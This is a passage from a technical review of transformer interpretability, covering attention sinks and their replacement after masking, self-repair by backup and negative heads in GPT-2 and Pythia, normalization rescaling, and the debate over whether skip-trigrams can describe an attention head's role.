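In CLIP, Lu and colleagues looked for patches that the summary token attended to more than to itself in layer 13. They masked those patches from layer 9 onwards, ran the layers again and repeated this until no new sinks appeared. After each round, a patch that had looked ordinary became a sink in place of the one just masked. Patches became sinks in a rough order, each only after enough of those ahead of it had been masked.

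Masking a sink raises the attention on the remaining tokens in proportion, so softmax alone cannot turn one of them into a new sink. Suppose a sink has half the attention and 256 other tokens have about 0.2% each. Masking the sink raises each of the others to about 0.4%. For one of them to take half the attention, its score would have to rise by about 5.5 relative to the others, so its key or the queries must change.

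Lu and colleagues trace the change to layers 9 to 12. At first, several patches are candidate sinks, and they suppress each other. Each candidate's value vectors point partly against the others' residual vectors, so a candidate shrinks when it attends to another. The MLPs amplify any small lead. By layer 12, a few patches dominate and the suppression has faded. Masking the leading patch from layer 9 onwards lets the next candidate grow. The measured vector directions support this account, but masking removes everything a patch contributes, so it does not show that suppression alone keeps the other candidates from growing.

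Later components compensate for the missing sink rather than attention repairing itself, so the effect depends on when the experimenter intervenes. When Lu and colleagues replaced the sink patches in the final layers of CLIP with nearby ordinary ones, no substitute sinks appeared. CLIP also got slightly better at matching images with captions. On one dataset, it ranked the right image first for 37.5% of captions, up from 35.3%.

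New sinks do not always form when the existing ones are removed. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) studies two language models that take graphs as input, with tokens representing the nodes. After all the sinks among these tokens were removed, new ones appeared at scattered positions in LLaGA but mostly did not appear in TEA-GLM.

A model may also have more than one way to form a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the beginning-of-sequence token to the sixteenth position in two Llama models. A sink formed at the token's new position, and another remained at the start of the text, where there was now an ordinary word.

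Some language models develop additional sinks without any intervention. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports them in several families of Qwen models and in models derived from Qwen. In DeepSeek-14B, certain uninformative tokens behave normally up to layer 22, where the MLP turns their residual vectors towards that of the first token and they become sinks. Such secondary sinks last for two to 22 layers.

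Secondary sinks appear at about the depth where the first token's sink is weakest, so Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for its decline. Softmax competition could produce part of this pattern, since a new sink takes weight from the old one, but it cannot explain why the first token's sink declines before the secondary sinks appear. The evidence is correlational, because Wong and colleagues did not weaken the first token's sink to see whether the secondary ones grew. They also leave open how secondary sinks affect the text a model produces.

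### Interpreting a null result

If removing a sink leaves the chosen measure unchanged, then by that measure the model did not need that token on those inputs, but it may still need some sink. In the example at the start of this section, masking the image sink raises the output by 0.009 and masking the text sink raises it by 0.15, but masking both raises it by 0.45. Each sink partly compensates for the loss of the other, like the two keys with equal values in the discussion of attention self-repair. Zhang and colleagues show that four models can do without their image sinks while the text sink is present. To find out whether those models need some sink, an experimenter would have to remove both kinds together and check for substitutes in later layers.

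The effect of removing a sink also depends on the method. Fesser and colleagues tested several interventions on silent sinks in pretrained vision models. Setting a silent sink's value to zero hardly changed the final representation of the image, but removing the attention to it or giving it an ordinary token's value was disruptive. A null result from value zeroing therefore shows that heads copy nothing important from the sink, but the sink may still be needed to keep attention weight away from other tokens.

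An experiment can also find no effect because it removed too few heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a model needs the first token even if it can do without some of the heads that attend to it. Removing one of those heads tests whether the model needs that head's output, while deleting the token changes the attention weights in every head that attends to it.

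Finally, the measure may miss the effect of removing a sink. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) masked the strongest sinks in Stable Diffusion 3, which turns random noise into a picture over many steps. Masking the top sink in each head of one layer did not measurably change how well the pictures matched their descriptions, nor did it lower scores from programs that predict which pictures people prefer. But in a separate comparison, masking the top sink changed the picture about six times as much as masking a random token. When they masked ten or more sinks, one of the preference scores also fell more than it did with random masking.

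The first null result is less surprising given how weak these sinks are. In the layer where they were strongest, the top sink received only about 9.5% of the attention on average, so masking it would raise the other weights by roughly 10%. In many language-model heads, masking the first token would make the other weights several times larger.

Wu and Summa limit their conclusion to the outcomes they measured. They see no conflict with Ran-Milo's proof that softmax heads need a sink for a certain task, because generating pictures may not require heads to switch off as that task does. They removed sinks only after training, so their experiment does not test whether the model needed them during training.

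## How an intervention on one head changes attention in later heads

Ablating one head can change attention in many later heads, even though keys compete only within their own softmax. A head adds its output to the residual stream, and later heads compute their queries and keys from that stream. Changing the output can therefore change the scores in later heads, and each affected softmax then redistributes weight among all its keys.

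### From one head's output to another head's scores

In a simplified example, a later head reads two positions, which hold the names Mary and John, and its query and keys are single numbers. The query is 2 and John's key is 0. Mary's key would also be 0, but an earlier head has written into that position and raised the key to 0.693. Mary's score is therefore 2 × 0.693 = 1.386, and John's is 0. Exponentiated, these scores are 4 and 1. The values are 1 at Mary and −1 at John.

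| Run | Exponentiated scores (Mary, John) | Weight on Mary | Weight on John | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Earlier head ablated | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Query halved | 2, 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Earlier head ablated, later pattern frozen | 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Ablating the earlier head raises John's weight from 0.2 to 0.5, although John's key, score and value do not change. An earlier head can also change the later head's query by writing to the position where that query is computed, as in the third row. Every score depends on the query, so this can change all the scores at once. In the last row, freezing the later head's attention weights removes the whole effect, because the earlier head influenced only a key.

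This is ordinary downstream causation, not a failure of modularity, and the same is true of redistribution within one head. But here a score has changed, so the ratio of Mary's weight to John's falls from 4:1 to 1:1, whereas masking a third key would leave that ratio unchanged.

### Name prediction in GPT-2 small

The best-studied case comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three heads, called name movers, that attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Researchers usually measure performance by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary", where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token.

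The name movers copy the right name because four earlier heads lower their attention to both occurrences of "John". These four heads attend to the second "John" and write into the last position, where the name movers form their queries. Wang and colleagues tested this connection with path patching. They replaced only what each earlier head sends to the name movers' queries, using that head's output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. For these four heads, the replacement reduced Mary's lead over John.

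Removing the name movers does surprisingly little damage. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated all three, Mary's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already worked out much of the reason. The name movers write their prediction into the last position, and later heads compute their queries from it. Two groups of later heads respond to its absence:

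| Later heads | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Attention to "Mary" after the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Lower Mary's logit | Falls |
| Backup heads | Raise Mary's logit | Rises |

A negative head attends to a word that earlier components already predict and lowers the model's confidence in it. A backup head copies names, but the name movers' output normally turns its attention away from the name they have copied. Without the name movers, the negative heads therefore attend less to Mary and the backup heads attend more, and both changes make the model more likely to predict Mary.

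McDougall and colleagues measured each group's share of the repair by comparing later components' direct contributions to Mary's lead before and after the ablation. The two negative heads supplied 39% of the total change, which does not mean they restored 39% of the original loss. The figure is for one task in one small model.

The backup heads are less fully explained. McDougall and colleagues edited the queries of later heads while holding the layer normalization scale fixed. Removing the direction that predicts "Mary" from the name movers' contribution made little difference to most backup heads. Some other part of that contribution must control them, but the experiment did not identify which.

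Gong and colleagues showed that the backup heads sustain the prediction. Ablating the name movers raises the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held those heads at their unmodified outputs, Mary's lead fell by a further 0.57. However, freezing a head's output blocks changes in both what it copies and where it attends, so the experiment confirms that the heads matter but not that they act through attention. The evidence that they do is still mainly McDougall and colleagues' analysis.

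### How widespread and how complete the repair is

Self-repair also occurs in ordinary text, not only in sentences about Mary and John. Rushing and Nanda studied it there in several families of models that are now old and mostly small. In Pythia-1B, for example, they took a million tokens and replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3.

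Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model family they tested, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. For a single head, the model sometimes repaired almost nothing and sometimes overcompensated, so that it did better without the head. An average can hide this variation. They doubted that self-repair had a single clear explanation.

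Later work suggests that repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that retrieve the right name and accounted for the fall in its lead, $H$, as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, $R$ is the suppression that negative heads no longer apply, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, including 0.32 from $R$ and 0.51 from $B$. $R$ was therefore 39% of $R + B$, the same share as in GPT-2 small. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the two studies chose their heads differently.

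Gupta and colleagues then compared Pythia models of different sizes after removing a similar contribution from each. They repeated the ablation while freezing the outputs of the later heads that had responded. The numbers are in logits, and a negative fall means the correct name's lead grew.

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in lead | Fall with backup heads frozen | Fall with backup and negative heads frozen |
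|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model recovered everything the ablated heads had contributed, while the largest lost about two thirds of it. One reason is that the largest model's negative heads suppress the right name much less to begin with, so there is less suppression to remove. Its backup heads still matter, since freezing them caused a loss of 0.30. Yet the direct contributions of all the remaining heads outside the negative group rose by only 0.07 in total. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in some heads cancel changes in others, but they have not tested this.

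They also tested whether later heads respond to the ablated heads directly or to the changes that the ablation causes in between. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads and left it in place for everything else. The negative heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded. In these models, the negative heads therefore respond fairly directly to the retrieval heads' output, whereas the backup heads seem to depend on a wider change in the residual stream. An experiment that cuts only the direct connection between two heads could miss most of the backup response.

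### Whether later heads switch on

The word "backup" suggests a head that waits for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this picture. They vary the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in an earlier component, where 1 is its normal strength, 0 removes the difference between the two possible answers, and −1 reverses it. Over this range, they find that the contribution of a later component $r$ is close to a straight line:

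$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 in a normal run and 0.2 once the signal is gone. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, the component offsets a fixed proportion of the earlier signal in every run, and ablation removes the signal being offset. If only these two runs are compared, the change can look like the component switching on to compensate for the ablation.

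They tested 81 later neurons and other directions in four models on true-or-false questions, and a straight line fitted 68 of them. In GPT-2 small's name task, a straight line fitted seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach, and all seven opposed the earlier signal. The fit is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these components. It does not show whether a head responds by attending differently, because the method measures only the head's effect on the answer.

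A softmax can produce a nearly linear response of this kind, so the later head needs no special mechanism for detecting upstream failures. In the two-key example, removing half of what the earlier head writes lowers the later head's output from 0.6 to 0.333, where a linear response would give 0.3.

### Freezing and replaying attention patterns

The most direct evidence that attention carries an effect from one layer to another comes from *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly. A misleading passage before the answer choices often made the models choose a particular wrong option.

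In each model, one or two heads in the middle layers largely determined the choice by copying whichever option they attended to. Earlier heads read the name of the wrong option in the passage and wrote to the positions of the answer choices, which changed the keys there. As a result, the middle-layer heads shifted their attention from the right option to the wrong one. Changed keys also redirect attention in the example with Mary's key, but here they cause an error instead of repairing one.

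Sun and colleagues checked the last step in Llama-3 8B by replacing the deciding head's attention pattern with the one from a run without the misleading passage. The probability of the correct answer rose by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 when they restored the head's entire output. Most of the head's contribution to the error therefore came from where it attended.

Two further experiments tested the connection between layers. To test whether the change in the deciding heads' attention is necessary for the effect on the answer, the first replaced the output of an earlier attention layer at the answer choices and froze those heads' patterns. This removed much of the effect. To test whether the change is sufficient, the second recorded the patterns that the replacement normally produces and replayed them in a run without the replacement. This reproduced much of the effect. Neither experiment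 accounted for the whole effect, so other heads or routes must carry the rest.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a sign of compensation through attention in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, they used a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". They chose a set of heads that carry information from "Sally" to the final word. In those heads alone, they weakened the part of the key at "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. When the set included enough heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts.

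Producing this effect required steering roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could produce the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. They suggest that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts attending to it instead.

The result is good evidence that changes in attention in other heads had reduced the effect of the steering. Redundancy alone cannot explain the result, because a head that always attends to "Sally" still does so when its pattern is frozen. Redistribution within the steered heads cannot explain it either, because their patterns were free to change in both versions.

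But the finding comes from a footnote about one example, and Kamath and colleagues leave a closer study to future work. They do not report which heads compensated, whether those heads attended more to "Sally" or shifted attention among other words, or whether their queries or their keys had changed. Freezing the patterns would also block changes that normalization causes in later scores. The proposed explanation is plausible given what happens in GPT-2 small, but confirming it would require recording the later heads' patterns during the steering.

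### Telling three effects apart

An intervention on one head can have three effects, and each needs its own experiment. Softmax competition can change attention weights within the edited head, and later heads can attend differently because their inputs have changed. Layer normalization can also partly compensate for what the intervention removed by rescaling the remaining signal, without any head attending differently.

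| Effect | What changes | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution in the edited head | The softmax normalizer, while the other keys' scores stay the same | Compare score masking with weight deletion in that head, with later patterns and normalization scales frozen |
| Different attention in later heads | Scores in those heads | Freeze their patterns during the intervention, or replay the changed patterns in an unmodified run |
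| Rescaling by the final normalization | The scale by which the model divides the stream | Freeze the outputs of all later components and let only this scale respond |

The first comparison works because only masking moves attention weight to the other keys. For key A in the running example, this redistribution accounts for a 0.043 difference between the two outputs. An experimenter who ablates a whole head, as in the name task, does not need this comparison.

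Later heads also apply a softmax, so a key's attention weight can rise even if its score does not. John's weight, for example, rose only because Mary's score fell. An experimenter can find the cause of such a rise by recording the scores before the softmax or by checking whether the ratio between two weights has changed.

Rushing and Nanda isolated rescaling by freezing every component after the ablated head and comparing the result with and without a change in the final normalization. Let $S$ be the scale before the ablation, $S'$ the scale after it, $\ell$ the correct token's original logit and $\Delta$ the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

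$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta$$

Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so dividing by the smaller scale amplifies what remains. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation removes all of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.31, because amplifying the remaining 9.5 by 2% restores 0.19. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

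The size of this rescaling effect depends on the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling, but they swapped a signal for its opposite instead of deleting it, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. Setting a head's output to zero (zero ablation) tends to change the scale most, so Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalization or avoiding zero ablation.

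Rescaling can also change attention, because models normalize the stream before each attention layer as well as at the end. If normalization enlarged the query in the two-key example by 10%, Mary's weight would rise from 0.8 to 0.82 with no change in the content of the stream. Freezing the later head's pattern would remove this effect along with every other change in its attention. To separate rescaling from the other causes, an experimenter can freeze the normalization scales and leave the patterns free. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, and the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so most of that increase did not come from rescaling.

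Some compensation can remain even when both attention patterns and scales are frozen. The intervention can still affect later heads through their values, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes for frozen attention weights, and MLPs can still respond to the altered residual stream. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to small sets of MLP neurons.

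## Whether a head's role can be stated without its competitors

Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs as a collection of skip-trigrams, together with simpler rules that use only the current token. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if this token came earlier and that token is here now, a certain next token is more likely". For example, a head might attend from "in" back to "keep" and promote "mind". If these rules described the model completely, one could say what the head does with "keep" and "in" without mentioning any other word in the sentence.

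Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected that a head that attends more to one token must attend less to another. The effect of the token "keep" therefore depends on which other tokens the head could attend to, and a list of skip-trigrams doesn't include that information.

### A task that skip-trigrams cannot solve

Shlegeris supported the objection with a task that has only four possible strings: PXQT, PYQF, RXQF and RYQT. The model sees the first three letters and predicts the fourth, which is T if P comes with X or R comes with Y, and F otherwise. This is an exclusive-or, so neither the first letter nor the second is informative by itself. Half the strings that contain P end in T, and the same is true of R, X and Y.

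Skip-trigrams add up, so each letter contributes a fixed amount to T's lead over F. Let $f$ be the first letter's contribution, $g$ the second letter's and $b$ the contribution of Q. The two strings that end in T require

$$b + f_P + g_X > 0, \qquad b + f_R + g_Y > 0$$

and the two that end in F require

$$b + f_P + g_Y < 0, \qquad b + f_R + g_X < 0$$

Adding the first pair gives $2b + f_P + f_R + g_X + g_Y > 0$. Adding the second pair gives $2b + f_P + f_R + g_X + g_Y < 0$, so no choice of numbers satisfies both.

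Two attention heads can solve the task. In the version below, the P head is active after P and the R head after R. Each value is how much reading the letter adds to T's lead.

| Letter | P head: exponentiated score | P head: value | R head: exponentiated score | R head: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| R | 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 100 | 1 | 100 | −1 |
| Y | 100 | −1 | 100 | 1 |
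| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After PX, the P head gives X a weight of 100/102, or 0.98. After RX, it gives X only 0.01, because R takes nearly all the weight. R has a value of zero, so it works like an attention sink that is present in only half the strings.

| String so far | P head's output | R head's output | T's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXQ | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| PYQ | −0.98 | 0.01 | −0.97 |
| RXQ | 0.01 | −0.98 | −0.97 |
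| RYQ | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

One head is not enough, even though its keys compete. Let $u_j$ be the exponentiated score of letter $j$, $v_j$ its value, $N$ the normalizer and $b$ whatever the model adds to T's lead without using the head. The weights sum to one, so the total lead is

$$b + \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{N} = \frac{\sum_j u_j\,(v_j + b)}{N}$$

The normalizer is positive, so it cannot change the sign. The numerator is a sum of fixed contributions from each letter, which leads to the same contradiction as before. With a single head, competition affects how strongly the model favours T, but not which strings it can separate. With two heads, the model adds fractions with different denominators, and the sum can have a sign that no set of skip-trigrams could produce.

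Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reports a similar result for trained models. In a stripped-down version of the Mary and John task, the model saw two names, then one of them again, and had to predict the other. A one-layer model with one head split its prediction about evenly between the two names, while a model with two heads was always right. In the two-head model, one head promoted both names and the other mostly separated them.

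Adhikari compares this to Shlegeris's argument, but the name task is weaker evidence against skip-trigrams because rules that take position into account can solve it. They can add 1 for a name in either of the first two places and subtract 0.5 for a name in the third. After "John Mary John", Mary has 1, John has 0.5 and every other name has 0. Knowing the positions doesn't help in the exclusive-or task, because each letter already has a fixed place.

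### Binding and blocking

Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, accepted the example and acknowledged not having realised that competition could produce this behaviour. But Olah defended skip-trigrams by comparing them to binding affinities in molecular biology. A protein has some tendency to bind to another, as a head has some tendency to attend from one token to another. Even if a rival with a higher affinity blocks the binding, it is still correct to say that the blocked protein has an affinity.

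The comparison is closer than it may seem. When several molecules compete for one binding site, the standard equation for the share of time that molecule $j$ occupies it is

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{c_j/K_j}{1 + \sum_k c_k/K_k}$$

where $c_j$ is the molecule's concentration and $K_j$ is a constant that is smaller the more tightly it binds. Suppose the ratio $c_j/K_j$ is 3. Alone, the molecule occupies the site 75% of the time. If a rival with a ratio of 96 arrives, its share falls to 3%, although its affinity has not changed.

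The 1 in the denominator represents the empty site, and ordinary softmax has no equivalent term. If every molecule bound more tightly, the site would be empty less often, but raising every score in a head by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores, unlike an affinity, which is meaningful by itself. The equation matches attention most closely in models such as gpt-oss, where a learned sink score adds a term for attending to nothing.

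Shlegeris and Olah agree about the arithmetic but disagree about what counts as understanding. For Shlegeris, one understands a parameter if one can tell its role without knowing the other parameters or the kind of text the model reads. The scores in the exclusive-or task fail that standard. For Olah, a list of affinities is a correct account of the mechanism, and working out which entries block which others is a further step. Shlegeris also mentioned informal tests in which rules of this kind described one-layer language models only moderately well, so the disagreement extends beyond artificial examples.

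### Five ways to state a role

The table gives five ways to state what the P head does with the letter X.

| The role is stated | Example |
|---|---|
| By scores and values alone | X has an exponentiated score of 100, and reading it favours T. |
| By advantage over competitors | X gets 50 times the weight of its competitors combined after P, and a hundredth of it after R. |
| For a range of inputs | Among the four strings, the head reads X only in the one that begins with P. |
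| For a set of keys | The first two letters together determine the output. |
| For the whole head | The head favours T after PX and F after PY, and does almost nothing after R. |

A useful statement of a head's role should predict what the head does on new texts and under intervention. Besides the exclusive-or task, two earlier examples are good tests of this. In one, keys C and D have the same value and share nearly all the weight, so masking either one changes almost nothing. In the other, a sink with a value of zero competes with A and B.

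### Scores and values alone

A score depends only on one query and one key, so it is the obvious place to look for a role that doesn't involve competitors. Kamath and colleagues break scores down further. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that tend to represent something recognizable, such as the name of an aunt or uncle. If $f_i$ are the parts of the stream at the reading position and $g_j$ the parts at the source position, the score is

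$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i \sum_j \,(W_Q f_i)\cdot(W_K g_j)$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features. The terms, plus a bias and whatever the features don't capture, add up exactly to the score.

Kamath and colleagues used the breakdown to find how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, score higher when a "yellow" feature in the query meets a "banana" feature in the key. Others, the discordance heads, score higher when the query contains "red" instead. They then weakened "yellow" and strengthened "red" in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

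The feature pairs therefore matter to the model's behaviour. But changing the query can change the score of every key the head reads, so the experiment doesn't establish that attention moved only because of the score at "banana". Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains scores, not the attention pattern, and that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to another. They can list the feature pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but have to search by hand for the ones that mattered.

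Other recent methods also analyze only the scores that go into the softmax. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates an "attention potential" for each pair of features from the model's learned parameters, without running the model on any text. These potentials are as close as any method comes to a role that is the same in every context. For a given text, the score is the sum of these potentials, each multiplied by the strengths of its two features, plus bias terms.

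Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find the relevant directions by comparing keys that match a query on one feature with keys that do not. In a small trained head that reads 16 positions, they exchanged the matching features of two keys, and all the attention moved from one to the other. This confirms that the directions are right, but it reveals little about competition, because a complete exchange of scores between two keys leaves the normalizer and the other keys' weights unchanged.

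In the exclusive-or task, X's score in the P head is the same after P and after R, but its weight is 0.98 in one case and 0.01 in the other. With the redundant keys, the scores correctly show that C and D both match the query, but you can't tell from C's score that masking C will have almost no effect. In the example with a sink, A's score stays the same when the sink's exponentiated score rises from 6 to 396 and the head's output falls from 0.2 to 0.005.

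A more realistic case is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends to the odd one out. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested it on 185 sentences of the form "these five cities are all in this country", each listing one foreign city. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The researchers then subtracted the averages and compared the directions of country queries and city keys. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine −0.47) and was nearly orthogonal to the keys of foreign cities (average cosine 0.01).

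The foreign city thus seems to attract attention because the head suppresses its competitors, even though it doesn't match the query particularly well. This explanation is uncertain because the cosines come from separate, simpler sentences and are not complete scores. If it is right, a list of the features that raise the foreign city's score would miss the main reason the head attends to it.

### Advantage over competitors

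One remedy is to build the comparison into the number. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the signals from earlier components that make a head attend where it does. They replace the softmax with relative attention, which is a key's score minus the average score of its competitors. With $n$ keys, it is

$$r_j = z_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} z_k$$

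Relative attention is linear in the scores, so one can divide it exactly among the earlier components that contributed to them. Franco and Crovella also show that it is positive whenever a key has more than an equal share of the weight. It can also be positive when a key has less than an equal share. In the running example, A's relative attention is about 0.2, but its weight is 0.3, which is less than a third.

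The average is a poor summary of the competition if one competitor is much stronger than the rest, as a sink usually is. Suppose A has a score of 5 and 99 other keys have a score of 0. A's relative attention is 5 and its weight is 0.6. If one of the 99 becomes a sink with a score of 10, A's relative attention falls only to 4.9, while its weight drops to 0.007. The exact advantage is the log-odds of the weight:

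$$\ln\frac{a_j}{1-a_j} = z_j - \ln\sum_{k \neq j} e^{z_k}$$

Here the exponential gives strong competitors the same influence they have in the softmax. A's log-odds fall from 0.4 to −5.0, in line with the fall in its weight.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, abandoned relative attention for the actual weight because the linear substitute had brought spurious components into their circuits. In the newer method, a signal is what one earlier component writes in one of the directions that the head's scores depend on. Let $c_{i,k}$ be the amount that signal $i$ adds to the score of key $k$. The method raises all the scores gradually from zero to their real values and gives the signal credit for the weight on key $s$ according to

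$$\text{credit}_i = \int_0^1 a_s(t)\left(c_{i,s} - \sum_k a_k(t)\,c_{i,k}\right)dt$$

where $a_k(t)$ is the weight on key $k$ at stage $t$. The bracket compares what the signal adds to the chosen key with the weighted average of what it adds to all of them. A signal that adds 3 to every score gets no credit. One that only lowers a competitor's score gets positive credit. The method then removes the signals with the most credit, one by one, until the key's weight falls below a threshold of roughly twice an equal share.

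This partly solves the problem that Kamath and colleagues described, since signals that hold competitors back now appear in the ranking automatically. The circuits also became much smaller, with the average number of connections falling from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small on the name task, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. But Franco and colleagues also changed the definition of a signal, so the reduction can't be attributed to the real softmax alone. Luger and colleagues, who work with a larger model, still listed the problem as unsolved in May 2026. They had examined one query and one key at a time, which would hide any logic that depends on competition.

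On the exclusive-or task, the log-odds of X's weight in the P head are 3.9 after P and −4.6 after R. These values predict the weight correctly, but X has a different value in each context, and one can tell that R caused the difference only by looking at the competitors' scores.

The method handles redundant keys better. Suppose keys C, D and E have exponentiated scores of 49.5, 49.5 and 1, and a single signal accounts for the high scores of both C and D. The credits for a key always sum to its weight minus an equal share, so the signal gets 0.495 − 0.333 = 0.16 for the weight on C. It would get 0.63 if it raised only C's score and left D's exponentiated score at 1, because D would then compete less with C.

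However, explaining the weight on C doesn't explain the output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the softmax gradient to trace importance back to the scores, and it gives C's score almost no credit because C and D are interchangeable. The two methods don't conflict, because one explains where the head attends and the other whether moving a little attention would change the output. For the same reason, a sink can have the greatest advantage in a head and contribute nothing to its output.

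### A stated range of inputs

It may be enough to say what a head does on its normal inputs. Among the four strings, "the P head reads X only after P" is true. Shlegeris imagined a language model with a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. In computer code, the head might attend to programming keywords and write nothing. Someone who looked only at how the head scores nouns would not discover this.

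Some small models depend on such regularities to communicate more than they read. In one toy task, two of the numbers 1 to 4 appear among irrelevant tokens, possibly the same number twice, and each pair has its own correct answer. A one-layer model with two heads learned to solve it. Each head had a strict order of preference and attended only to the most preferred number present:

| Head | Order of preference |
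|---|---|
| First | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| Second | 1, 4, 3, 2 |

Suppose the text contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to the 3. It would have attended to a 2 if one were present, so its output can rule out the pair of 2 and 3. It promotes the answers for 3 with 1, 3 with 3, and 3 with 4. The second head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, and promotes the answers for 4 with 2, 4 with 3, and 4 with 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote.

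The value at 3 is the same whatever else is in the text. But the head reads it only when there is no 2, so training can shape the value to indicate both that a 3 is present and that its competitor, 2, is absent.

This makes masking misleading. Suppose the text contains 2 and 3, and an experimenter masks the 2 in the first head. The head now reads the 3 and promotes answers for every pair containing a 3 except the correct one. The experimenter wanted to know what the head does without information from the 2, but has made it output false information. Value zeroing at the 2 would avoid this, because the head would still attend to the 2 but copy nothing from it.

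Luger and colleagues point out that a head can implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by giving A's keys higher scores than B's. They want to know how often heads do this, but nobody knows how common it is in large models.

Even in a narrow range of inputs, the same behaviour can have different causes. Franco and colleagues found that one of the name movers in GPT-2 small receives different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, the mark would not help, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The description "it attends to the name that occurs only once" fits both cases but doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms.

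A description of a head based on one range of inputs can also be badly wrong outside that range. Luger and colleagues examined a head that an earlier study had described as measuring the width of lines of text. On a broad sample of text, it also connected the parts of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". In the examples, it appeared to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but in a systematic test its attention was strong only up to 1986.

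Olah and Shlegeris draw opposite conclusions from this kind of difficulty. Shlegeris doubts that anyone can understand a model's internals without referring to the text it processes, and thinks researchers should accept that dependence. Olah is willing to use such information, but wants explanations that still hold on unfamiliar inputs, where it matters most to know whether a model is safe. In terms of Olah's comparison, a list of affinities and a list of the proteins present are enough to work out which will block which, but the affinities can't be recovered from a record of one mixture, because that record doesn't determine what would happen in another.

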